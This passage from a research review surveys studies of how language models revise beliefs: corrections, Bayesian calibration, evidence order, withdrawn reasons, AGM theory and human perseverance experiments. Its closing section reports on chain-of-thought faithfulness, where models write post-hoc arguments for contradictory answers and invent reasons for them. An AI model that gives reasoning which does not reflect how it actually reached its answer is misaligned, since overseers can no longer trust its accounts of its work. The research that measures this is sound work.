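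Suppose there are only three possible rules: ascending order, a sum above 10, and a gap of at most 5 between the largest and smallest numbers. The first triple is (3, 8, 1) and the answer is "no". These numbers add up to 12, so the sum rule is eliminated. The second triple is (-1, 7, 8) and the answer is "yes". The gap here is 9, so the gap rule is eliminated too, and only ascending order remains. Then the host announces that the first answer should have been "yes". Now only the sum rule fits both answers, so the model has to drop ascending order and return to a rule it had eliminated.

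Xu and colleagues count three kinds of failure:

- *Failed stay*: the new evidence leaves the correct set unchanged, but the model gives a wrong set.
- *Failed update*: a correction changes the correct set, and the model does not give the new one.
- *Failed isolation*: the model is right when it sees only the evidence, but wrong when the messages also contain irrelevant remarks, such as flattery, time pressure or a confident endorsement of a wrong candidate.

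They ran each conversation three times and counted it as a failure if any run failed. A 60% failure rate could therefore mean that anywhere from 20% to 60% of individual runs failed. The table gives the rates for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from 2026.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Rules: stay | Rules: update | Rules: isolation | Circuits: stay | Circuits: update | Circuits: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
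| Original model | 47.0% | 60.0% | 83.7% | 43.2% | 62.7% | 95.4% |
| With added instructions | 49.0% | 69.0% | 81.4% | 47.4% | 63.5% | 81.4% |
| After training on rules | 6.0% | 8.0% | 18.6% | 20.0% | 21.4% | 34.9% |
| After training on circuits | 31.0% | 34.0% | 41.9% | 12.1% | 15.9% | 16.3% |

The older Qwen2.5-7B failed 97% to 99% of the time on every measure. Larger models did better. In a pilot study of 135 Rule Discovery examples with irrelevant remarks, the error rate was 20.0% for GPT-5.2, 31.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 46.7% for Qwen3.5-Plus.

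An update counts as failed if the model gives any wrong set, not just its old answer. Qwen3.5-9B had a 60% failure rate after corrections, but it also failed 47% of the Rule Discovery conversations in which the correct set had stopped changing. Much of the 60% may therefore reflect a general difficulty in working out which rules fit.

Two examples show how different the failures can be. In one, only one rule still fit the evidence, that the middle number must be either higher or lower than both its neighbours. The model then rechecked the triple (9, -3, -6), for which both the rule and the host gave "no". It treated this match as a contradiction and rejected the correct rule, leaving it with none. In the other example, a corrected reading left only one possible fault, a break in the fourth resistor. The model misread the description of that fault, rejected it, and chose a fault that the old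 reading had supported. It may have been defending an earlier answer or made an ordinary misreading, since either would produce the same text.

Models also failed more often when the correction came long after the flawed evidence. This may be because they lose track of distant evidence, or because a longer delay gives them time to write more answers based on the flawed evidence and become committed to those answers.

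### Can models learn to update?

Xu and colleagues first tried instructing the model to keep a set of valid evidence, discard anything the host had corrected, recheck every candidate and restore those that fit again. As the table shows, these instructions barely helped Qwen3.5-9B and sometimes made it worse. They helped Qwen2.5-7B more, cutting failed updates on rules from 98% to 80%.

Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, worked much better. The reward was the number of candidates in both the model's set and the correct set, divided by the number in either. If only A is correct and the model answers "A or B", it earns 1/2. Across both models, training cut failure rates by an average of 70.9%. Some of the improvement carried over to new tasks. Training on rules alone reduced Qwen3.5-9B's failed updates on circuits from 62.7% to 21.4%. The models also became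 better at ignoring irrelevant remarks, although the training examples contained none. Their scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge hardly changed.

These models can therefore learn to restore a candidate they have eliminated, but the training doesn't show why they failed to do so before. It reduced failed stays as well as failed updates, as we would expect if the models had simply learned to check candidates more carefully.

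When Xu and colleagues asked the original model to rank all the candidates, the ones that a correction had restored often stayed near the bottom. In other cases, the model ranked a correct candidate first but left it out of its answer, so some failures happen when the model turns its ranking into a set.

The researchers also took the average difference between the trained and untrained models' activations and added it to the untrained model's activations. This cut the untrained model's failed updates on rules by 92.3%, but they had picked the settings that worked best on those same examples. With the same settings, failed updates on circuits fell by 23.5%, which is the fairer estimate of how well the method generalizes.

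### How far does confidence move?

BeliefTrack treats each candidate as either possible or ruled out, so it cannot show whether a model's confidence moves by the right amount. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) measured this in seven open models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters.

The first of their three tasks was to estimate the bias of a coin from 100 flips. If every bias is equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

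probability of heads on the next flip = (1 + number of heads so far) / (2 + number of flips so far)

For example, after 7 heads in 10 flips, the probability of heads is 8/12, or 0.67. The models usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller ones often stayed too close to 0.5 and the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1.

In the second task, the models saw a user's ratings of 50 films, with the titles removed, and descriptions of four types of user. They had to infer which type the user was and use that to predict the user's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues measured how far each set of probabilities was from the Bayesian one on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap). If the correct probabilities are 70% and 30% and a model gives 90% and 10%, the distance is 20.

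| Model | Distance for user type | Distance for predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The larger models were better at identifying the user's type, but their rating predictions were further from the Bayesian ones. The models could not match the Bayesian predictions exactly, because they were given only each type's average rating for a film, while the Bayesian calculation used the full distribution of ratings. That does not explain why the larger models did worse. They may have put too much probability on a single rating, as they did with the coin.

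Some models' predictions improved modestly when the prompt told them which user type they had inferred. These models had information about the user that they did not fully use unless the prompt included it. Belief revision, as defined earlier, requires updating whatever depends on the belief, so a test that asked only about the user's type would miss this failure.

The third task added people who describe their situation with a slant, such as patients who exaggerate or play down their symptoms. The models had to judge how urgent each case was. Halfway through the conversation, the best models assigned a probability of about 0.80 to the patient's true reporting style, but they did not reliably use that estimate to judge urgency. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, models raised 54% to 95% of "urgent" cases to "emergency".

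*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) also found that models' estimates of patients' risk moved more after worsening evidence than after matched improving evidence. An estimate of 0.2 has more room to rise than to fall, so the researchers divided each change by the room available. With strong evidence, the worsening evidence still had the larger effect in 66.8% of comparisons and the smaller effect in 27.5%. If a model with this bias had called a patient high-risk, it would seem to stick to that judgment when the patient improved, even if the earlier judgment had no effect on how it updated.

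### Does the order of the evidence matter?

Under Bayes' rule, the order in which evidence arrives should not affect the final belief. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested this with biological hypotheses, such as that a drug makes a gene more active in a certain type of cancer cell. They gave models ten experimental results, one strongly supporting the hypothesis and nine neutral. They placed the supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true.

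They measured the differences in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two odds. One deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26, which raises confidence from 0.50 to 0.56.

| Model | Extra effect when the supporting result comes first (decibans) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained to output a probability directly | +1.01 |
| Qwen3-30B, without written reasoning | +0.69 |
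| Qwen3-30B, with written reasoning | +0.20 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | -0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5 | -0.27 |

When the supporting result came first, it had more effect on Qwen3 and slightly less on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Its position made no clear difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. These order effects are all small. When confidence is about 0.50, the largest shifts it by six percentage points and Claude's shifts it by less than two.

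The model received all ten results in one prompt and gave one probability at the end, so it had no earlier answer to stick to. In a conversation, the same preference for early evidence could easily be mistaken for commitment to an earlier answer, because the first evidence would produce that answer and later evidence would then seem to change it too little.

Other studies have also found that the order of evidence affects what models conclude. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models equal amounts of evidence for and against what they already believed. The models were more likely to keep that belief when the supporting evidence came first. Paraphrases of one document were often nearly as persuasive as separate documents, so the models were counting some evidence twice. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a language model had to estimate an unknown function from a few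 measurements. Its final estimates depended on the order of the measurements, unlike those of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for the task. *Ask WhAI* (2025) reports that a simulated paediatrician's belief in a diagnosis depended on the order in which it consulted specialists. That result is harder to interpret, because changing the order of a conversation can also change what the participants say.

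Igoe and colleagues also compared the size of each change in confidence with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. Every model they tested overreacted on average. Qwen3 without written reasoning overreacted most, changing its log-odds by about eight times too much. At that rate, a result that should raise confidence from 0.50 to 0.56 would raise it to about 0.86. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 overreacted less. A version of Qwen3 they had trained to make well-calibrated forecasts came closest to the right size of change, and its remaining error was within the margin of uncertainty.

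Models therefore do not have a general tendency to update too little. The larger models in *BayesBench* updated too much on coin flips, all of the models overreacted to biological evidence, and Gemma gave too much weight to opposing advice in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. If a model that normally overreacts keeps a wrong answer, a general tendency to update too little is a poor explanation.

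### Following the true answer through a game

In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. If the replies are accurate, the true answer always fits them, so under Bayes' rule its probability should never fall. When a question splits the remaining probability in half, the reply should double the true answer's probability.

*Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* used this game to test Qwen3 models, tracking the log-probability they gave to the true answer after each turn. The models struggled to update even when the researchers controlled for question quality, which matters because even a player who updates well can learn little from the reply to a poor question. Further training taught the models to update coherently.

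*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) gives a formula for the same kind of measure. If b(t) is the probability that the model gives the true answer after turn t, the change in belief is

change at turn t = log b(t) − log b(t − 1)

A rise from 0.02 to 0.04 counts the same as a rise from 0.2 to 0.4, since both double the probability. The researchers used this proportional change as a training reward, so models learned to ask questions that brought them closer to the answer.

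The measure needs only one number per turn, but it tracks only the probability of the true answer. Suppose a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.05 throughout the game. It may have put most of the other 0.95 on its first guess or spread it over hundreds of possibilities. The model is holding on to an answer only in the first case, and detecting this would require tracking the probability of the first guess as well.

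### Can a reader tell anchoring from failure to update?

Outside artificial worlds, researchers often have only a transcript as evidence. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell et al., 2026) studied six open models that looked for the cause of faults in cloud software. A single fault can set off alerts in many connected components. The models received the alerts and had to propose three likely causes. In most runs, they worked as agents that could call tools to inspect the system before answering.

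The researchers drew up a list of 16 reasoning failures and had GPT-5 label 3,073 transcripts. Two of the failures bear directly on why a model keeps a wrong answer:

- *Failure to update belief*: the model does not revise or retract a claim after later evidence contradicts it. For example, it blames a database for discarding data, a tool then shows that the database is normal, and the final answer still blames it.
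- *Anchoring*: the model settles on one hypothesis early and does not explore alternatives. The labelling rule looks for fewer than two reasonable alternatives in the transcript.

The average transcript contained about five of the 16 failures. Failure to update belongs to a group of procedural failures that were far more common in Llama 3.2 3B and the two Qwen 3 models than in the larger models. Anchoring belongs to a group that was more common in Llama 3.2 and Command R+, and less common in the Qwen models. The two groups therefore vary differently across models, although each also contains other failures. When a transcript showed either failure to update or anchoring, the model was at least 15 percentage points less likely to identify the cause correctly.

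Two of the researchers checked 30 of the labelled transcripts, and agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), which suggests that readers can apply the definitions consistently. However, 30 transcripts are few for 16 labels, and the single score does not show how well readers separate these two labels.

Even perfect agreement would not reveal the cause of a mistake. The definition of failure to update covers evidence the agent never registered, evidence it gave too little weight and evidence it explained away. The anchoring label implies a cause because its full name includes "premature commitment", but the evidence for it is a narrow search. In one example from the definition, an agent plans to inspect three components but inspects only one. That agent may be committed to a hypothesis, or it may have lost track of its plan. The same mistake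 can also receive both labels. Readers can therefore separate two patterns of behaviour, but they cannot tell from the transcript alone whether commitment caused either one.

### Would the model have done better without an earlier answer?

Most of these studies don't test how the model responds to the same evidence when it hasn't already committed to an answer. In BeliefTrack, the model answers after every turn, so its context contains several of its own answers when a correction arrives. The fault-finding agents' context also includes their earlier speculation.

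In *BayesBench*, Samanta and colleagues gave models the same coin flips either one at a time in a conversation or all together in a fresh prompt without the model's earlier replies. The smaller models sometimes gave visibly different estimates in the two formats, which could be due to either the earlier replies or the conversational layout. The larger models' estimates differed less between formats but were still poorly calibrated, so earlier replies cannot explain most of their error.

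In a similar comparison on the medical task, models either read the facts of a case with neutral acknowledgements in between, or talked to a simulated patient and gave advice along the way. With accurate patients, five of the seven models gave the correct level of urgency a probability 0.05 to 0.17 lower after the conversation than after reading the facts. Their own advice may have influenced them, but the simulator had also rewritten the facts in the patient's words, so the evidence was not quite the same.

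The biological forecasts are the clearest evidence that models can update poorly without commitment, since those models misjudged the evidence with no earlier answer in the prompt. Commitment could still make updating worse in a conversation. BeliefTrack could test this by adding a condition in which the model sees the same readings and correction but none of its earlier answers.

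## What do models do when the reasons for an answer are withdrawn?

The corrections in BeliefTrack replaced one piece of evidence with another. Experimenters can also test support withdrawal, in which the user retracts a reason for an answer without replacing it or asserting that the answer is false.

Suppose a model identifies a bird as an eagle because of the caption and the hooked beak. The user then explains that the caption came from another picture. The model should keep its answer, because the beak still supports it. If the caption were its only reason, it should drop the answer. A model that rationalizes would keep the answer in both cases, and in the second it would find a new reason.

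A test therefore needs both cases where the answer should stay and cases where it should change. A model that always keeps its answer will get the first kind right and the second wrong, while one that always drops its answer will get the first kind wrong. To do well on both, a model has to check which reasons remain.

### People keep beliefs after the evidence has gone

It is often hard to say how far new evidence should move a belief. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, point out that withdrawing evidence can set a clearer standard. If all the evidence for a belief turns out to be worthless, the belief should return to where it was before, although people's beliefs often don't.

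*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) showed this with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. The participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the researchers told them they had done well or badly. The researchers then revealed that they had chosen this feedback at random in advance. Participants accepted the explanation, but the false feedback still influenced how they rated their ability and how well they expected to do next time. In the second experiment, observers who had watched the whole session, including the debriefing, also kept their first impressions of the participants, even though they had no performance of their own to defend. A longer debriefing, which explained how impressions can outlast their evidence, generally removed the participants' false beliefs about themselves.

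To find the cause, Anderson and colleagues gave 60 students two invented case studies of firefighters. For half the students, the cases suggested that risk-takers make better firefighters, and for the other half, that they make worse ones. The students wrote an explanation of the pattern, and most were then told that the cases were fictitious. All of them estimated how much more often successful firefighters choose the risky option than unsuccessful ones do. Among students who had not been told the truth, the average estimates of those given opposite cases differed by 66 percentage points. Among those who had been told, they still differed by 37 points, more than half as much.

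The researchers propose that an explanation stops depending on the evidence that prompted it. A student who has worked out why boldness helps in a fire still has that explanation after the case studies are withdrawn. A second experiment, in which only some participants wrote an explanation, supported this account. A language model's chain of thought could have the same effect, because it stays in the context after the user withdraws the evidence. The model could then keep its answer because it treats its own explanation as evidence, even if it has no tendency to defend its answers.

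### Must a belief go when its reasons go?

Philosophers disagree about whether these participants were irrational. On the foundations theory, a belief needs reasons, and a person who loses all the reasons for a belief should give it up. On the coherence theory, a person may keep a belief as long as it fits with their other beliefs. Gilbert Harman defended the coherence theory in *Change in View* (1986), partly by appeal to debriefing experiments. He argued that people rarely remember why they came to believe something, so they could not follow a rule that tied every belief to its original reasons. In his view, they should drop a belief if they conclude that their reasons for it were bad, but not merely because they have forgotten them.

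Forgetting cannot explain why a language model keeps its answer in a withdrawal test, since both the original reason and its withdrawal are in the context. The two theories can still differ on what the model should believe, and the standard formal theory of belief change shows how.

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published that theory, known as AGM, in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that contains everything its members imply. Contraction removes a sentence, along with anything else that has to go so that K no longer implies it. As *Syntax-Preserving Belief Change Operators for Logic Programs* (2017) puts it, contraction adds no new beliefs. Revision adds a sentence φ and keeps the set consistent. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) describes the link between them, called the Levi identity:

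K * φ = (K ÷ ¬φ) + φ

To revise K by φ, the agent first contracts K by "not φ", then adds φ and whatever follows. For example, to accept that the bird is not a parrot, it gives up "the bird is a parrot" and then adds "the bird is not a parrot". When support is withdrawn, only contraction is needed, so the model should stop relying on the withdrawn statement without concluding that it is false.

Suppose an agent's belief set K contains "every cat is an animal", "Milo is a cat" and therefore "Milo is an animal". The agent then contracts K by "Milo is a cat". AGM allows it to keep "Milo is an animal", because K does not record which beliefs were derived from which. Keeping it also fits the idea behind AGM that the agent should change its beliefs as little as possible, which *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) calls minimal change. A foundations theorist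 would drop the conclusion, and so would a truth maintenance system, a program that stores the reasons for each belief. Benchmarks can avoid this dispute by asking only what follows from the remaining premises, since the answer is then "unknown" on either theory.

*AGM-Bench* tests whether models obey six of the theory's rules, called postulates, when they receive new information:

- *Success*: the agent believes the new information.
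- *Consistency*: its beliefs do not contradict one another, unless the new information contradicts itself.
- *Inclusion*: it believes nothing beyond its old beliefs, the new information and what these imply together.
- *Vacuity*: if the new information does not conflict with its old beliefs, it simply adds the information.
- *Extensionality*: two ways of stating the same information have the same effect.
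- *Preservation*: beliefs unrelated to the new information stay as they were.

As Camargo (2026) stresses in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, these are standards for rational agents, so an agent that breaks them does not refute the theory. Across 2,400 artificial scenarios, all seven models in *AGM-Bench* usually satisfied Success and Consistency but regularly broke Inclusion and Preservation. After several revisions in a row, the models kept information that the user had retracted and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled single revisions better than the ordinary chat models but got worse faster as revisions accumulated.

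### An answer with two reasons

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tests models on questions where an answer can stay correct after one of the reasons for it is withdrawn. The model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The model answers "B". The user then withdraws the statement "B has priority" and repeats the question. B still has the highest score, so the answer should stay the same. In the companion case, A scores 9 and B scores 7, so withdrawing B's priority should change the answer to A.

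The test covered ten open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and almost all their initial answers were correct. After the withdrawal, the models were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay. They abandoned more than half of the answers they should have kept, and kept at most 7% of those they should have changed. A tendency to defend first answers would have produced the opposite result.

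The models vary widely around the average. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the ten, first when they answered directly and then when they wrote a short chain of thought.

| Model | Should stay, direct | Should change, direct | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.2 | 98.9 | 60.6 | 99.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.4 | 92.6 | 9.0 | 95.8 |
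| Qwen3-14B | 17.1 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.7 | 55.8 | 97.5 | 43.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.2 | 99.9 | 86.0 | 99.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.1 | 96.8 | 94.3 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.8 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| Average of all ten | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |

OLMo-3's direct answers almost exactly match those of a model that eliminates the initial candidate and picks the better of the other two. That strategy gets every case right where the correct answer changes, so the 93.1% is weak evidence that models reconsidered the scores properly. The 93.1% still shows that they can compare numbers, which rules out poor arithmetic as the reason for the 46.7%.

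The models' written reasoning contains the same mistake. In one case, S had priority and a score of 837, X had 774 and U had 701. After the user withdrew S's priority, Gemma 3 12B and 27B both correctly wrote that they now had to choose by score, but then wrote that X had "the highest score at 774". This error counted against their own initial answer. Park and colleagues chose this case because so many models got it wrong, so it illustrates the error but does not show how common it is.

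Gemma 3 4B is the exception. When it reasoned in writing, it kept nearly all of its good answers but was right in only 43.2% of the cases where it should have changed, fewer than when it answered directly. With written reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B also kept slightly more of its good answers, but its accuracy when the answer should change fell from 96.8% to 81.5%. These results are consistent with written reasoning helping a model find grounds for its initial answer, but a model that misread the withdrawal could produce the same numbers.

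All ten models gave their initial answer as a single letter, so they had no written explanation that could still support it after the evidence was withdrawn. In the first experiment of the firefighter study, every participant wrote an explanation. The priority test therefore does not show whether models would be more likely to keep their answers if they had to explain them before the withdrawal.

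### Logic problems and moving people

Park and colleagues adapted three older question sets in the same way. In bAbI, the model gets two reports, that Mary moved to the kitchen and then that she moved to the garden, and must answer where she is. The correct answer is still the garden if the user withdraws the first report, but changes to the kitchen if the user withdraws the second. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, the task is to judge whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown given a list of premises. The table gives average accuracy for the ten models.

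| Task | Before withdrawal | Should stay, direct | Should change, direct | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

In FOLIO, the correct answer stays the same when the user withdraws a premise that the conclusion does not need, such as "Anna is a teacher" in an argument about whether Milo is an animal. Accuracy still fell by half, to slightly below chance for three options. But the 500 test problems are variations on only 24 originals, so the exact figures are less reliable than they look.

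ProofWriter is a better test of whether models notice a second reason for an answer. One problem stated that the bald eagle is blue, that it is big, and that if it is big then it is blue. The user withdrew the first statement, but the other two still implied it. All five models whose reasoning the researchers examined got this wrong. Llama 3.1 8B found the rule but wrote that it needed the eagle to be big, "which is not enough", although the user had not withdrawn the statement that the eagle is big. When the user withdrew the rule too, Qwen3-32B correctly wrote that it could not derive that the eagle is blue, but then answered "false" instead of "unknown". In AGM terms, it performed a revision when only a contraction was needed.

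In bAbI, by contrast, the models answering directly did slightly worse when the answer should change, so the tendency to drop good answers depends on the task. The figures also include problems that a model got wrong from the start, so a failure after the withdrawal is not always a failure to revise.

### Does the earlier answer matter?

Park and colleagues also checked whether the models were relying on their earlier answer. They blocked attention from the last position in the prompt, where the model begins its reply, to either the original evidence or the earlier answer. In priority cases where the answer should stay, blocking the earlier answer raised average accuracy by 0.9 points, while blocking the evidence lowered it by 12.3. If the models had been keeping their answers because they could see them, blocking the earlier answer should have made them drop good answers more often.

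But the average again combines opposite effects. With its earlier answer blocked, Qwen3-4B kept 22 points more of its good answers, and Gemma 3 4B kept 18 points fewer. In bAbI cases where the answer should change, blocking the earlier answer lowered accuracy by 16.4 points, although removing a commitment to that answer should have made changing it easier. The block was also incomplete, because information about the earlier answer could still pass through other positions in the prompt. In addition, the researchers compared separate runs with separately generated conversations. Deleting the answer, as Kumaran and colleagues did, is a cleaner test.

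### Instructions and training

Reminding models that other reasons might remain did little, on average, to fix the problem. Park and colleagues told five models, for instance, to exclude the withdrawn evidence and keep the previous answer if the rest still supported it. Across the four tasks, such instructions raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points in cases where the answer should stay the same, while general advice to read carefully raised it by 1.4 points. On the priority task, the gains were 8.6 and 7.0 points respectively, so general advice that didn't mention the remaining evidence produced most of the benefit there.

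Training worked far better. The researchers trained the same five models on several hundred examples from one task at a time, using only the correct final answers. In cases where the answer should stay the same, average accuracy on new problems from the same task rose by 31.5 to 53.2 points. On the priority task, all five models reached at least 98.8%, without getting meaningfully worse at changing their answers.

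Little of this carried over to other tasks. Training on the priority task raised accuracy in the "should stay" cases by 6.0 points on FOLIO, 2.0 on ProofWriter and 5.8 on bAbI, but Llama 3.1 8B got 10.8 points worse on FOLIO. The models may have learned to answer one kind of question without learning to look for remaining reasons in general. Xu and colleagues saw more transfer when they trained models on BeliefTrack, but they rewarded models for listing every candidate that still fit, which requires rechecking the evidence.

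### Tests that find the opposite

Dhanda (2026) reports in *DeltaLogic* that small models often keep outdated answers. Dhanda asks a model a logic question, adds or removes a premise, and asks again with the edited list of premises. Inertia is the share of cases in which the model keeps an initially correct answer after the edit has made it wrong. Inertia was 60% for both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and 20% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Qwen3-1.7B was right every time the new premise supported the conclusion, but never when an edit removed the support or contradicted the conclusion.

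This could be commitment, but a model that simply favoured "true" whatever the premises were would produce much the same results. Neither of those two Qwen models ever answered "uncertain" after an edit, even though that was the correct answer whenever the support was gone. The inertia measure can also mislead. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "uncertain" after every edit and still had an inertia of 40%, because it had sometimes answered "uncertain" before the edit as well. Each model was also tested on only 20 or 30 problems.

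Dhanda's results conflict less with those of Park and colleagues than they seem to. Dhanda's problems with removed support came from ProofWriter, and Qwen3-4B got none of them right. When Park and colleagues tested the same model on cases where the answer should change, it was right in only 15.4% of those from ProofWriter but 91.0% of those from FOLIO. A model can therefore seem to keep its answers too often on one set of logic problems and change them far too readily on another.

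*DeltaLogic* also has no problems in which an answer survives the loss of a reason, so it cannot detect when a model wrongly drops such an answer. *ReviseQA* (Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, 2025), which adds and removes facts and rules over several turns, has the same limitation because it removes premises only when the answer should change. Models often fail to stay consistent on it. An earlier benchmark, *Belief Revision* (2024), includes cases in which a new premise should leave the conclusion unchanged, and models that were good at updating often did worse on them.

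### Does "withdraw" suggest that the answer is wrong?

People seldom take back a reason and repeat their question unless they expect a different answer. A model that has learned from human conversation may therefore treat the withdrawal as a hint that its answer was wrong. Changing the answer would then be closer to yielding to user pressure than to overlooking the second reason. The hint might be real evidence in ordinary conversation, but not in the priority task, where the rule and the scores determine the answer whatever the user thinks.

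The FOLIO results fit this reading, since models changed their answers even when the withdrawn premise was irrelevant to the conclusion. A comparison with Kumaran and colleagues also supports it. Gemma 3 12B never changed its visible answer when they repeated the question with blank advice, but it gave up a correct answer in about a quarter of the priority cases where the answer should stay. Repeating the question is apparently not enough to make this model switch, though the tasks are very different.

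Other results are harder to explain as a response to a hint. Park and colleagues tried the instruction "Do not change an answer merely because a withdrawal occurred." Together with a similar instruction, it raised accuracy in the "should stay" cases by only 1.8 points on average, and by 9.4 on the priority task, where general advice to be careful had already added 7.0. Gemma's written reasoning also suggests that it misread the task, taking the withdrawal of S's priority to mean that S itself was withdrawn, as a candidate withdraws from an election. If so, the task's wording partly caused the mistake, and a phrase such as "the line about priority was a typing error" might produce fewer mistakes.

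A direct check would remove the same reason twice, once by announcing the withdrawal and once by showing the shortened list of evidence without comment, as Dhanda did. If a model drops a good answer only after the announcement, it is reacting to the wording. If it drops the answer both times, it has probably missed the reason that remains.

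## Is the answer settled before the reasoning is written?

In most of the experiments described so far, the conversation contained the model's initial answer. A model may also settle on an answer internally, before it writes any reasoning. Its chain of thought is then post-hoc, and a reader who sees options compared in it may wrongly conclude that the comparison produced the answer.

A model can settle on an answer early and still be open to revising it, just as someone who is sure a shop is open may change their mind on finding the door locked. Researchers have mostly studied when models settle on an answer, and much less how contrary evidence affects that answer afterwards.

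### Cutting, replacing and corrupting the reasoning

The standard behavioural tests come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The researchers had a model with 175 billion parameters reason in writing about multiple-choice questions, then edited the reasoning and asked for the answer again. They made four kinds of edit:

- *Truncation*: they deleted everything after a given sentence and made the model answer at once. If the answer stayed the same, the model did not need the deleted sentences to reach it.
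- *Error insertion*: they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there.
- *Paraphrase*: they had a language model reword the beginning of the reasoning and let the original model continue, to check whether the exact wording carried hidden information. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all the question sets.
- *Filler*: they replaced the whole chain of thought with dots.

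In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model used the altered figure, even though the question still gave 24%. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The table shows how often truncation and inserted errors changed the answer, averaged over the places where the researchers made each edit. A score of 0 means the answer never changed, and 1 means it always changed.

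| Questions | Truncation | Inserted error | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model hardly needed its reasoning to answer easy science questions. On seven of the eight question sets, a smaller model with 13 billion parameters depended on its reasoning more than the large one did.

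Inserting errors changed more answers than truncation did on all eight sets. So a model that can reach its answer without its reasoning may still follow that reasoning to a different answer. Some of the difference could be chance, because the model wrote the rest of its reasoning anew after each error.

Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots to check whether models benefit just from having more tokens to compute with, and found no gain in accuracy. Later researchers used the same replacement to test whether the answer depends on the reasoning. *CASE* (2026) counts how many of 500 answers change when dots replace the reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a single set of three dots because repeated dots give less reliable measurements.

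An unchanged answer in these tests shows that the model could reach it without the missing text, but not that the model had already settled on it. The model may have worked out the answer only when forced to give one.

### Plausible arguments for contradictory answers

Researchers can also look for post-hoc reasoning without editing anything. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions. In each pair, the correct answer to one question is yes and the correct answer to the other is no. For example, they asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river.

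Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts. In the paper's example, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. It also answered no to the second question in 126 of 200 attempts, now arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either argument might persuade someone who hadn't seen the other.

The researchers counted a pair as a contradiction only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself on 13.5% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.4%, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04%. When they let Claude 3.7 Sonnet think for longer, its rate rose slightly. It now invented reasons to answer yes or no to some questions it had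 previously declined for lack of information.

A rival explanation is that the wording of a question affects which facts a model recalls. For example, models often gave different release dates for the same film. In 52% of the contradictory pairs, the typical model changed only its facts, which might reflect faulty recall or a choice of facts to fit the answer. In another 18%, it kept its facts and changed its argument, which recall cannot explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that a model's activations partly revealed the leaning before the reasoning began.

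On a given type of question, the models leaned towards yes or no and gave reasons to match. But the study did not present them with evidence against their answers, so it does not show whether they would keep that leaning when faced with such evidence.

### Reading the answer from a model's activations

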